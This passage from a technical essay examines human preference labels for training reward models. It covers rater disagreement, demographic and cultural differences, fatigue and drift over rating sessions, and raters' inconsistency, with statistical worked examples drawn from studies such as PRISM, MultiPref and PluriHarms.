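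To tell whether raters interpret a criterion differently or have different values, developers could define the criterion and ask again. If the raters in the necklace example are told that "helpful" means useful to someone in a hurry, and they now agree, their original disagreement was about the word. If they still disagree, they probably want different things. Speech researchers face the same uncertainty with "naturalness", which one listener may take to mean clear sound and another convincing emotion.

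A prompt can be ambiguous too. Someone who tells a chatbot to pretend to be a database server might want it to describe itself in character or to behave like a command line. The best response may be to ask the user which they meant, and knowing the raters' values would not settle which of the two answers is right.

### What raters disagree about

The most direct evidence on the causes of disagreement comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for which the researchers obtained the individual labels behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the differences between each rater's scores into preferences for about 12,000 pairs. They restored the pairs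 with the most disagreement, which the public version had left out.

A pair counted as contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Of all pairs, 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Raters had significant preferences on both sides for 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

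| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
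| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Raters are well known to prefer longer responses in general, but Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters often disagree about how much detail is right.

Moral disagreement seems most likely in the categories concerning safety and refusals, which were common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2. The choice of prompts surely explains part of this difference, since MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers. People are unlikely to disagree about whether to refuse a harmless request, such as one for a hot pot recipe. The share of disagreement that involves morals or politics therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developers choose.

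Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. Their categories make this plausible but don't prove it. When raters disagree about two responses of very different lengths, length is an obvious explanation, but raters choosing at random would also disagree about some of these pairs. Nobody asked the same raters to judge the pairs again, and three researchers who independently classified the same new examples agreed only moderately on the causes (a chance-corrected score of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

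Many of these disagreements are easy to settle for a chatbot's users. A person who likes short answers can ask for them, and a developer can offer a length setting. Averaging is a bigger problem when one answer has to serve everyone, as with a rule about which requests to refuse.

### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model that took account of disagreement would give the two responses in a contested pair closer scores than those in an agreed pair. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on Llama-3-8B, including one trained to predict the average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. On held-out pairs, that model's average gap between responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The gap was 1.22 for contested pairs and 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

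They also tested whether a small gap between two responses' reward scores could warn that raters disagree. They measured how often a contested pair had a smaller gap than an uncontested one, which would be 50% by chance. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 45.8% on MultiPref and 48.2% on HelpSteer2. Nemotron, a much larger public reward model, scored 40.0% on MultiPref. All three results were below 50%, so a small gap did not indicate disagreement.

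Training on all the raters' labels, instead of one majority label per pair, should in theory help, because a pair that splits raters evenly should end up with a score gap near zero. In the experiment, the Bradley-Terry model still reached only 43.8% and 48.9%, possibly because a reward model has to estimate scores for new responses from their text. If it has learned that more detail usually wins, it may score a detailed response much higher even when the detail is what people disagree about.

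Similarly, language models that act as judges can fail to distinguish contested pairs from those on which people agree. With a prompt from a public chatbot benchmark, a judge named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of the contested ones. In contested pairs where one response complied with a harmful-seeming request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Labels from such a judge would make a policy question that divided people look settled.

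### Twenty-five opinions on the same answer

Four raters per pair are too few to show how opinion is distributed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels for each item, each from a different person. They chose 50 open-ended prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

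People often disagreed, and for some pairs the labels were spread almost evenly over all the options. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by Shannon entropy, which rises as the labels spread more evenly over the categories. But entropy doesn't depend on the order of the categories. A panel split evenly between 1s and 5s has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a panel split evenly between 3s and 4s, and less than the 2.3 bits of a panel spread evenly over the whole five-point scale. The items with the highest entropy therefore aren't necessarily the ones where raters split into opposing groups.

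The researchers compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language-model judges. All three kinds of score tracked the human averages less well for the responses people disagreed about most. This was also true among responses with similar average ratings.

Some of this drop follows from how the items were chosen. If ratings cover the scale almost evenly, their mean must be close to 3, so the means of the most contested responses can't differ much. Chance then affects their order more, because even the average of 25 such ratings has a standard error of about 0.28. The results show that reward models are least useful for ranking these responses, but it is harder to tell whether the models misjudge people's opinions or people have no clear collective ranking to predict.

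### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing people to choose a winner can also make them seem to disagree more than they do. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking 20 Malaysians which responses were acceptable. The 107 prompts came from recurring topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged the three responses to each prompt. They could accept any number of responses and gave a short reason for each decision.

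The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Someone could reasonably accept either year, and a procedure that keeps only the most popular answer would discard one of them.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Keeping only the winner would discard a response that also had majority support. Individual participants accepted two or three responses in 70% of cases.

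The figure of 79% follows almost entirely from participants' general willingness to accept responses, so it doesn't show that they were divided by culture or values. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If every decision were an independent coin toss with a 65% chance of acceptance, a given response would win a majority 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have at least two such responses. When approval had to be unanimous, 21.5% of prompts had two or more accepted responses, compared with about 18% expected from coin tosses.

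Chua and colleagues put more weight on the reasons participants gave. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Their reasons suggest that they found real merit in the second response, though a few selected examples can't show how often this happens.

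The study is still useful for interpreting comparisons. If raters would accept either response but have to choose one, they may choose arbitrarily or because of a small difference in style. Their labels would then look like disagreement.

### Differences between countries, ages and political groups

Comparing groups is another way to look for stable disagreement. If all raters had the same probability of choosing a given response, large groups of older and younger people would choose it at about the same rate. A reliable difference between the groups therefore shows that at least some raters differ in a lasting way.

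PRISM was designed to find differences in values. Its participants were born in 75 countries, and its instructions encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects. They agreed that it is important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, rating each quality between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with answers spread widely above and below that.

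*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* found that model rankings varied with participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 placed four places lower among American participants, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since drawing 100 participants at random was enough to change the order of the leading models. Rankings also varied with the subject. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in those on free topics, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

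In the representative American sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice no more than 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model had broad appeal, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time. Different values could explain this, but so could small differences between the models' answers to a particular prompt, if several models are about equally good.

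Groups may also rank models differently because they talk about different things. Older participants, for example, were more likely to discuss elections and travel. To control for topic, the researchers looked for clusters of people who had asked the same question. One cluster, on whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven non-religious people. Preferences still differed within such clusters, but each cluster is too small to attribute the differences to a particular trait.

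A much larger study found that model rankings varied most by age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report on 23,404 people in the United States and Britain who compared 28 models. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

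The statistical model behind these results estimates the effects of age, politics and ethnicity together, so a difference between age groups isn't just a difference in their political views. But many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in score can move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so the age effect may partly reflect what people of different ages ask about.

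Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom raise these issues. If so, a low rate of ethical disagreement in such data would be unsurprising.

### Why group membership predicts so little

Studies of harmful content measure group differences more directly, because people from different groups label the same texts. Their results range from strong effects to almost none:

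- *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that raters' ethnicity and gender consistently explain part of the polarisation in labels for toxic and hateful text.
- *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examines labels for social media posts about American elections. On a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, political ideology had an association of 0.27 with labelling a post as speculation and 0.17 with labelling it as hate speech. Most other associations were weaker.
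- *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong demographic signal in toxicity ratings, especially for age, but a weak one in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations. That dataset had 123 ratings for each conversation and a great deal of disagreement, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation.

A difference between groups of raters can be large and still explain little of the variance in their labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which studies labels of whether tweets are sexist, attributes 92% of the variance to differences between the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. At those odds, 85% of Black raters would call a borderline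 tweet sexist if half of White raters did, but only 99.8% would call an obvious one sexist if 99% of White raters did. The difference could therefore decide the label of a borderline tweet, even though it looks unimportant when averaged over all tweets.

The 80/20 example shows the same thing for comparisons. Suppose raters belong to two equal groups, and one picks A 90% of the time and the other 70%. Few studies find gaps this wide. Two raters drawn at random from the whole population disagree 32% of the time, and two from the same group disagree 30% of the time on average (18% in the first group and 42% in the second). Group membership accounts for only 2 of those 32 percentage points. The other 30 could come from individual taste, different readings of the question or mistakes.

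The majority in each group prefers A here, so ranking A first suits both majorities. An average is more misleading when the groups favour opposite responses, because the larger group then decides the ranking. That can happen on a few important prompts and barely change a dataset's overall statistics.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested how well language models learn to predict individuals' ratings. Models given only a person's demographic traits usually did worse than models given an identifier for that person and their earlier ratings. At least one previous study found the reverse, so the result may depend on the data. But it fits the finding that demographics reveal very little about how harshly someone scores. Weak demographic effects therefore don't imply that people lack stable preferences, because two people of the same age, sex and politics can consistently want different things.

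### Responses that are too alike

The responses in a dataset also limit which kinds of disagreement can appear in the labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the language model produces only secular answers, the labels can't reveal this difference, however many people the developers ask.

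To test how common this is, the researchers wrote responses that expressed different values and showed them to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice. For most prompts, the choices included one response at each end of a value dimension and a balanced one between them. The two main dimensions came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

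Preferences varied widely within every country, but people didn't form two camps. Most scored near the balanced position, and many scored some way towards either end. Chance accounts for some of this spread, because each score rests on only a few choices, about seven if the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts. With seven choices, people picking at random among the three responses would also have scores centred on the balanced position, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

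The answers of 21 language models covered a much narrower range of values than people's preferences did. In English, nearly all of the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to a prompt, which is usually the most that developers show raters, often none of them leaned towards traditional values.

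Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions, using PRISM's prompts. To make the labels as consistent as possible, they had a language model choose whichever response better expressed the intended value. Models trained on the original responses from PRISM's 21 models expressed that value better than untrained models only slightly more often than chance. When the researchers instead asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. Preference labels can therefore show little disagreement about values because the responses being compared barely differ in them.

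## Fatigue and drift over a rating session

People don't judge their hundredth item exactly as they judged their first. They may pay less attention, get used to the buzz in a synthetic voice, or find a quicker way to decide. The mean doesn't show these changes because it leaves out when in the session each rating came.

Averaging can offset some changes in raters' judgements over a session, but not others. Adding raters reduces random errors, and shuffling the items turns a steady drift in scores into random error. Neither helps if tired raters start skimming and picking the longer answer.

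### More random error

Suppose the random errors in scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 for fresh raters and 1.2 for tired ones. If the errors are independent, a panel of tired raters has to be 2.25 times as large as a panel of fresh raters to give an equally precise mean, because that is the ratio of the two variances (1.44/0.64).

Averaging cancels rating errors only if the errors average zero. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale gives a 3 on average, whatever the clip. Such ratings pull the averages for good and bad clips toward 3, however large the panel.

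Guessing has a similar effect on comparisons. Suppose response A is 1 point ahead under the Bradley-Terry model, so attentive raters choose it 73% of the time. If raters guess 30% of the time, A's share falls to 66% and the fitted gap falls to 0.67. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.67 more precise but doesn't bring it back to 1. A still wins, but the reward model learns a smaller lead for it than for a response with the same true lead that raters judged while fresh.

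### Drift and the order of items

Suppose each rater hears 100 clips and scores rise by 0.3 points over the session. If everyone hears the clips in the same order, the last clip scores 0.3 points higher than an equally good first clip. Averaging the scores of a thousand raters leaves the same error as averaging those of ten. The ITU warns in its MUSHRA standard that if everyone hears the items in the same order, experimenters can't tell whether the judgements reflect the order or the quality of the items.

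If each rater hears the clips in a separate random order, every clip has the same average position and gains 0.15 points on average, so the expected ranking stays the same. By chance, a clip may still come late for more raters than others do. The gain from a single rater varies between 0 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and averaging over 20 raters reduces this to 0.02. All the scores are still about 0.15 too high, but that matters only if someone compares them with scores from a shorter test.

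Drift hardly affects a direct comparison, since the rater judges both items at nearly the same time. It can affect preference labels that developers derive from ratings given an hour apart.

### Shortcuts

Suppose attentive raters prefer the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, while tired raters skim and always choose the longer one. If 30% of the labels come from tired raters, the shorter answer gets 49% of the votes (0.7 × 70%). The fitted reward gap changes from 0.85 in its favour to 0.04 against it.

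Showing pairs in random order spreads tired raters' labels evenly across them, but these raters' bias toward longer answers still removes some correct votes from every pair in which the shorter answer is better. Where the bias is strong enough to make the longer answer win, collecting more labels the same way would not correct the result.

### When raters make the same errors

A larger panel also helps less when raters' errors are correlated. Suppose each rater's error has variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. Each error then has a part common to all raters, with variance r × s², and a private part with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging n raters leaves the common part untouched and divides the variance of the private part by n:

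variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With s = 1 and r = 0.1, the average of ten ratings has a variance of 0.19, compared with 0.10 if the raters' errors were independent. With a hundred raters the variance is 0.109, and adding more never brings it below 0.10, the variance that ten independent raters would give.

Fatigue could produce this kind of correlation if raters work the same long shifts or reach the difficult items at the same point in a session. The formula covers only how much the mean varies around its expected value. If the whole panel leans towards longer answers, the expected value shifts by an amount that doesn't depend on r or n.

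### What happens in long tests

*Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* reports a small but statistically significant rise in listeners' ratings towards the end of a long test of synthesized environmental sounds. The paper suggests that listeners had got used to the flaws in the sounds, and it describes a similar effect in a test of wind noise in cars.

In contrast, ITU's MUSHRA standard notes that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to flaws after hearing them often, which would lower their scores. Both could be true of different sounds, since a listener might learn to ignore a steady hiss and to notice a brief click. Experimenters therefore can't subtract a standard amount of drift from every test's scores, but random order works whichever way the scores move.

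Fatigue doesn't necessarily make ratings less reliable. *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue* (Schatz, Egger and Masuch, 2012) reports three laboratory tests with audio, video and web tasks, in which fatigue was measured with a questionnaire, blink rate and electrocardiograms. After 90 minutes of active testing, participants showed measurable signs of fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable. The paper recommends 90 minutes as the limit for similar tests. Comparing two long answers and checking their facts is harder than rating a clip, so annotators of model responses may reach their limit sooner.

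The closest evidence on full working days comes from marking a language exam. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters who scored spoken answers from TOEFL, a test of English. They worked under four schedules that differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked without a break. Of about 14,000 answers, 5,446 already had a "true" score, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

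Accuracy was high overall, but raters who worked shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours in three two-hour sessions. This suggests that breaks matter as well as total hours.

A decline in rating quality is harder to detect in preference labels because there are no true scores to check them against. Agreement between raters is a poor substitute, because it could rise if tired raters all began choosing the longer answer.

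### Limits on clips and sessions

Listening-test standards try to prevent fatigue mainly by keeping each task short. For MUSHRA, ITU recommends clips of about 10 seconds, preferably no longer than 12, partly to avoid tiring listeners. Hearing 12 versions of a 10-second clip once each takes about two minutes. ITU also advises experimenters to ask about only one quality at a time, since several questions about the same clip can overburden or confuse people.

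For crowdsourced tests, the 2018 edition of P.808 recommends short tasks that last a couple of minutes and contain 5 to 15 clips in random order, according to *Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach* (Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues, 2020). Ideally, workers should repeat the training after 60 minutes. Experimenters should also check for people whose ratings never vary or who finish suspiciously fast. ITU replaced that edition with *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), which is now in force.

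A limit on each task doesn't limit a worker's session, because workers can do several tasks in a row. The 2018 edition suggests bonuses for workers who do this, ideally until they have rated at least half the clips. If more workers rate the same clips, differences between raters distort the results less. But the bonuses encourage workers to keep rating when they are tired.

ITU's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018) recommends no more than 20 clips in a speech test and 50 to 70 pictures in an image test. It notes that without a moderator, experimenters can't be sure participants aren't tired.

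*The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) limited how many clips each rater could judge. Every hour, raters also had to pick the better of two clips for which the organisers knew the answer. This was meant to check that their surroundings were still suitable, but it could also catch raters who had stopped listening carefully.

*A time-scale modification dataset with subjective quality labels* (2020) describes stricter rules for rating sped-up or slowed-down audio. Laboratory sessions lasted at most 20 minutes and covered about 200 files. Anyone who wanted to continue first had to take a break as long as the session. Online sessions initially had 100 files, but the researchers cut them to 60 after participants commented on the length.

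The researchers also rescaled each session's scores, using the average and spread of the scores for the same files. This correction can remove a shift that affects a whole session, such as a rater being harsher one evening, but not a drift during the session.

### Twenty preference judgements in a row

In their experiment comparing reading and listening, Broukhim and colleagues also tracked how people's judgements changed over 20 randomly ordered prompts. Readers averaged 79 seconds per trial and listeners 136 seconds, or roughly 26 and 45 minutes in total.

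Time per trial fell by about 16% for readers and 9% for listeners with each standard deviation increase in trial number (nearly six trials). Over the whole session, that works out to a drop of more than 40% for readers and about a quarter for listeners. Listeners could speed up less because they had to play each response in full before they could replay it or skip around.

Listeners' ratings stayed level. The estimated change was 0.03 points per standard deviation of trial number (95% confidence interval −1.02 to 1.07), which rules out a drift of more than about 3.5 points out of 100 over the session. The trend for readers wasn't significantly different. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people had become more efficient and weren't making less effort.

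That may be right, but a steady average can't establish it. A rater who starts giving every longer response a 70 and every shorter one a 50 still averages 60. Guessing could also leave the average unchanged while making individual ratings less accurate. Researchers could test for these changes by checking whether length has a stronger effect in later trials and whether ratings of the same response become more scattered. The experiment's attention check came at the start, so it couldn't catch people who stopped reading carefully halfway through.

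The result also covers less than an hour of work, and Broukhim and colleagues had removed any clips that people might find offensive or distressing.

### Signs of labelling on autopilot

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looks more directly for a change of strategy, by counting how many times in a row each of three annotators gave the same label when rating the sentiment of texts. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was consistent for two annotators and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common in the later batches, where agreement between annotators fell most steeply.

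The texts themselves can produce longer runs of the same label, so longer runs don't prove that annotators had stopped thinking. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label accounts for 60% of the texts and the others for 20% each, the average rises to 1.8. The falling agreement makes carelessness more plausible, but harder texts could also lower agreement.

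Run lengths are easier to interpret in comparisons if developers randomize which side each response appears on. A careful rater's choices of left and right should then form runs of two on average, whatever the responses contain. Longer runs would suggest the rater favours one side. But someone who always picks the longer response would pass this test, because the longer response is equally likely to be on either side.

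*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes an experiment that tracked annotation time and quality over extended sessions of preference labelling. The experiment randomly assigned 15 professional annotators to a simple choice, a five-point scale or a new format that the paper proposes. With only five people per format, one or two annotators who tire quickly could easily make a format look more tiring than it is.

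### Distressing content and full shifts

Stress could affect preferences as well as attention. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people under prolonged strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measured effects.

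The strain could come from the comparisons themselves, if the prompts concern abuse or self-harm, or from raters' other work, such as moderating violent content for the same contractor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare model responses.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small shift in ratings could carry through to the trained model. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more sympathetic response. The share of all labels favoring that response rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, which creates a reward gap of 0.12. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model (τ = 0.1), an ideally trained model's odds of producing that response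 rise by a factor of about 3.3. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The shift occurs whether or not raters' errors are correlated, but correlation makes it harder to measure. In another of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, so the raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Testing the reward model on labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift, because those labels contain it too.

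The paper's proposed pilot would compare the emotional style of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, at three stages of training, using 200 prompts. The pilot could show whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. But a difference between stages wouldn't show that tired or distressed human raters had caused it, since another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for comparisons newly generated for Tulu's training.

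No public preference data seems to follow raters through full shifts or show how their choices change with the time of day or after distressing prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters. The datasets usually lack records of breaks, workload and what raters had seen earlier, and often of raters' other assigned tasks. Timestamps also don't show a rater's local time unless the dataset includes a time zone.

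With those records, developers could send the same pairs to randomly chosen raters early and late in their shifts. A change in the labels then couldn't come from differences between the pairs, such as harder prompts arriving late. Repeating some pairs with the same rater would also show whether that rater's choices had become less consistent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 53% at the usual significance level, developers would need about 4,400 independent labels from each part of the shift, and more if each rater supplied many of them.

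## Raters who do not repeat their own answers

A well-rested person may still answer the same question differently next week. If people waver around a real preference, averaging enough labels shows which response they lean towards. But averaging can't reveal a preference if they have none and answer only because the task requires it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings in preference datasets don't express a real preference. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political question months apart were often hardly related. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is a judgement formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It contains some information, but a different wording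 of the question might have produced a different answer. For example, people choose differently when the same odds are described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

When ratings are averaged, non-attitudes narrow the fitted gap between two responses without favouring either, as tired raters' guesses do. Constructed preferences can bias the average towards one response, because the same wording may push every rater the same way.

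### Similar prompts, different scores

Preference datasets rarely ask a person the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms. They used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had dealt with. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

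Both figures include differences that the raters may have had good reason to report. PRISM's participants scored responses, and the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. Someone who asks a question twice and gets a better answer the second time should score that answer higher.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked people to score the harmfulness of the prompts themselves. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two, so similar prompts may differ in harmfulness by design. Only seven pairs were similar enough for the analysis, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them should get different scores. In one of those four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its students. The published percentages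 imply that the four pairs account for about two-thirds of the 240 inconsistencies.

The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers considered the two versions equivalent.

| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
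| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The two prompts about the app have almost equal averages, but more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart, and one gave them 93 and 12. The differences in each direction cancelled out, which makes this pair the clearest example of what averaging can hide. One rater gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, but the whole panel also scored the first version higher, perhaps because of the wording or because raters saw a real difference between the requests.

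Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The higher figure probably comes from a larger set of 43,933 pairs in their appendix, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. That set seems to consist mostly of comparisons between different models' first responses to the same prompt, since *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* counts 42,306 of these. Participants were supposed to give different models different scores.

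### Forty-four repeated answers

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. They then sorted the cases by what they thought had caused the difference.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
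|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 91, 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with the user's political statement | 63, 85 |

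The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so, as they acknowledge, the 57% figure can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. The categories also depend on their own judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes and cite this pattern as support for their categories, but the type of content was one of the criteria they used to assign them.

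*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* examines a different set of 44 repeats, not selected for inconsistency, in which a participant received identical responses, usually from two related models. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point, and by no more than 6.25 points in three-quarters of cases. Fewer than a quarter would therefore count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. However, most of these responses appeared side by side, so the result shows that people can use the slider steadily without establishing that their opinions last.

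The repeated scores that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a test of consistency over time may not come from separate occasions. After the first message in a PRISM conversation, participants saw two responses from the same model to each further message. If the two were identical, the participant scored the same text twice on one screen. Some of the published examples clearly come from later in a conversation, such as a reply to a user's thanks. Four of the nine examples also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the slider started there, some raters may have scored one of two identical responses and left the slider for the other where it was.

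A comparison between identical responses has no effect on a reward model's training, because the model gives both the same score. But a rater who gives the same response two scores 50 points apart may be just as unreliable when comparing two different responses, and those labels do affect training.

### Are strict raters more consistent?

The paper's claim that inconsistency biases the average rests on another measure, which doesn't use repeats at all. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

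inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of as many of the rater's scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their inconsistency doesn't cancel out as random noise would.

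But a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme, because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm. A rater who gives 10 to the question about recording grades and 60 to the one about students' personal details looks inconsistent on this measure, while one who gives both 100 looks perfectly consistent.

The scale's upper limit may also create part of the link between strictness and consistency. Suppose a lenient rater gives three prompts on a serious theme 40, 60 and 80, and three other prompts 10, 20 and 30. The variance is 400 within the theme and 680 across all six prompts, a ratio of 0.59. A stricter rater adds 40 points to every score but can't go above 100. The scores on the theme become 80, 100 and 100, the other scores become 50, 60 and 70, and the ratio falls to 0.31. The stricter rater looks almost twice as consistent, even though the two differ only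 in severity.

This objection is my own; the paper doesn't discuss it, and the appendix reports no control for it. Dividing by the rater's own variance corrects for people who use less of the scale throughout, but not for scores that pile up at one end. In mild themes the effect would reverse, because lenient raters' scores would pile up at the bottom of the scale. The share of the correlation that this effect explains therefore depends on the mix of themes. Simulating raters who differ only in severity would give an estimate of that share.

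According to the abstract, removing the less consistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures look too high. The 13 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the panel's two halves, so removing one half moves the overall mean by only about 6.6.

The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if a majority scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from the whole panel, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% matches the two counts added together, 28 out of 150, though the researchers may have calculated it from a smaller set of prompts.

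Some verdicts would change no matter which raters were removed. If 52 out of 100 people call a prompt harmful, most of a random 50 of the 100 will disagree with that verdict more than a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't compare its result with removing a random half, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changes come from inconsistency. The two halves also differ in severity, which by itself would change verdicts on borderline prompts.

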